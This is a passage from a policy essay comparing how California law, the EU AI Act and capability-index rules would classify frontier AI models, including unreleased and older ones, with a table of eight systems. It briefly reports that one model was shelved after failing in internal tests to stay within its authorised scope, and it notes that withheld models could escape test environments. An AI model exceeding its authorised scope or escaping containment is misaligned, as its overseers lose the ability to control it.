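Whether a law classifies models or whole systems has legal consequences. California's definition covers models, so adding new software around a model doesn't change its status. The European category also covers models, though Annex XIII lets the Commission consider access to tools. If a law classified whole systems, a customer who wrote a better harness could create a new frontier system in an afternoon, without any training or the developer's knowledge. The one-third rule would not make that customer a provider, because it counts only training.

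A workable compromise is to classify the model but test it with the strongest harness and largest inference budget that a determined user could plausibly have. The tester would publish those conditions with the score and repeat the test when better tools appeared. Everyday rankings could still use a standard harness, though the reasoning setting can still change which model leads. In late November 2026, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led one widely used index only at its maximum reasoning setting. At a lower setting, the leading models tied at 62.

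### Unreleased models

A model can be capable, and possibly dangerous, before anyone outside the company has used it. Zvi's *AI #162* describes a leak in spring 2026 which revealed that Anthropic was keeping a model called Mythos, larger than its Opus models, internal until it was ready. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

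The record rule based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) excludes unreleased internal models because it compares only released ones. An internal model could qualify under the Frontier Model Forum's criterion, which requires wide deployment only for the older models used for comparison.

California's compute threshold also applies before release. Large developers must normally report the risks of internal use to the state every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but the public gets a transparency report only when the company deploys the model. If GPT-6.1 Astra is above the threshold, the state should receive information about its internal risks even if OpenAI never releases it.

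The European position is less clear. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the Union market, although one recital extends this to some internal uses, such as processes essential to a product the company sells. Ansari cites legal work by Matteo Pistillo concluding that the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the duties would apply when a company runs a model for its own staff. A model that writes a large part of a company's software might well be essential to its products, but the Court of Justice has not had to decide this.

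Withholding a model removes the risk that customers will misuse it, but thieves can still steal it, it can escape from a test environment, and its developer can use it to build stronger models. Anthropic now limits that last use. According to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, it will not let a new frontier model work on research into more powerful AI for the first 14 days after training, though safety research is exempt. It has also postponed the training of its next flagship from November 2026 to January 2027, the article reports. Kaplan has proposed a similar pause for the whole industry, according to IT之家. For such a rule to work, a company has to decide whether a model is at the frontier on the day training ends, before any outside index has scored it.

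California's proposals of November 2026 would make a model's legal status depend much less on whether it has been released, because independent testing would cover every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Evaluators would still have to decide which unfinished versions to test, since one training run can produce hundreds.

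A withheld model can also reach the public under another name. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, but it does not appear to have said whether the new model is GPT-6.1 Astra with more training. If it is, the European Commission would treat both as one model, because it counts all later training by the same provider as part of the original model. Under a rule based only on releases, GPT-6.2 Astra would count as an entirely new model.

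### Former leaders

GPT-4 is the easiest borderline case, because nobody disputes that it was a frontier model in March 2023. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* scores it at 126 on the ECI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 in an early calculation, and Epoch AI's figure in November was 169. GPT-4 trails by 40 to 43 points, depending on which Astra score is used. On a benchmark as steep as the one in the earlier examples, where Astra solved 90% of the problems, GPT-4 would solve 11% to 14%.

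Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice the compute at which the EU AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. It puts Claude 3 Opus, which took the lead from GPT-4 in 2024, at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, also above the threshold. If OpenAI still offered GPT-4 in the EU and wanted to avoid the duties that follow from this presumption, it could easily argue that the model no longer matches the most advanced ones. The Act gives providers of models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, so the question may never arise for a model this old.

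### Eight systems under four rules

The table applies four rules to eight systems, using public information up to early December 2026. A model meets the record rule if it had the highest ECI score on release. The relative threshold is a tenth of the largest known training run, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The European column shows only whether compute creates the presumption, since the Commission could also classify a model by its capabilities.

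| System | California's threshold (10^26) | European presumption (10^25) | ECI record rule | Relative compute threshold (5 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No: about 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes: about twice the threshold | Yes: led on release | No: dropped out when Grok 3 appeared |
| Grok 3 | Yes: about 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes: about 46 times the threshold | No: o1 was still ahead | Yes: about nine times the threshold |
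| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown: OpenAI has published no compute total | Unknown: same reason | Yes: 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 | Unknown: no compute total |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unknown: Anthropic has not said which 2026 models are below | Unknown: no compute total | Yes: 174, against 169 for Astra | Unknown: no compute total |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | No: about 9.7 × 10^24 | Unknown: the estimate is only 3% below the threshold | No: 149.7, when others had passed 155 | No: about a fifth of the threshold |
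| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen2.5-32B | No: about 3.5 × 10^24 | No: about a third of the threshold | No: o1 was ahead | No: about 7% of the threshold |
| Evo 2 | No: about 2.2 × 10^24, and limited to DNA | No: not general-purpose, and below the threshold | No: the index ranks general models | No: about 4% of the threshold |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown: no compute total | Unknown: no compute total | No: OpenAI withheld it | Unknown: no compute total |

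No system in the table clearly qualifies under all four rules. Grok 3 comes closest and is the only one that clearly exceeds California's threshold, but it was never the most capable model. GPT-4 exceeds the European threshold even though it is more than 40 points behind. Fable 5.2 leads the index but may be below California's threshold, since Anthropic says most of its 2026 models are.

For the three newest closed models, every cell that depends on compute is "unknown". Their developers can fill in those cells from their own records, and regulators may be able to obtain the figures. Everyone else knows more about the compute behind GPT-4, an obsolete model, than about the compute behind the systems the rules were written for.

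The entries in the record column are less certain than they look. Claude Opus 5.5 came out less than three weeks after Astra and set no record on the ECI. Epoch AI's new statistical method gives a 72% probability that Astra is the more capable of the two, so there is roughly a 28% chance that the rule excluded the more capable model. The order of models can also reverse on specialised versions of the index. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

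Different indexes can also rank different models first. Before Fable 5.2 appeared, Astra had the highest score on the ECI, while PYMNTS reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A law based on record scores would have to name one index, and the organisation that maintained it would gain considerable influence over which companies had legal duties.
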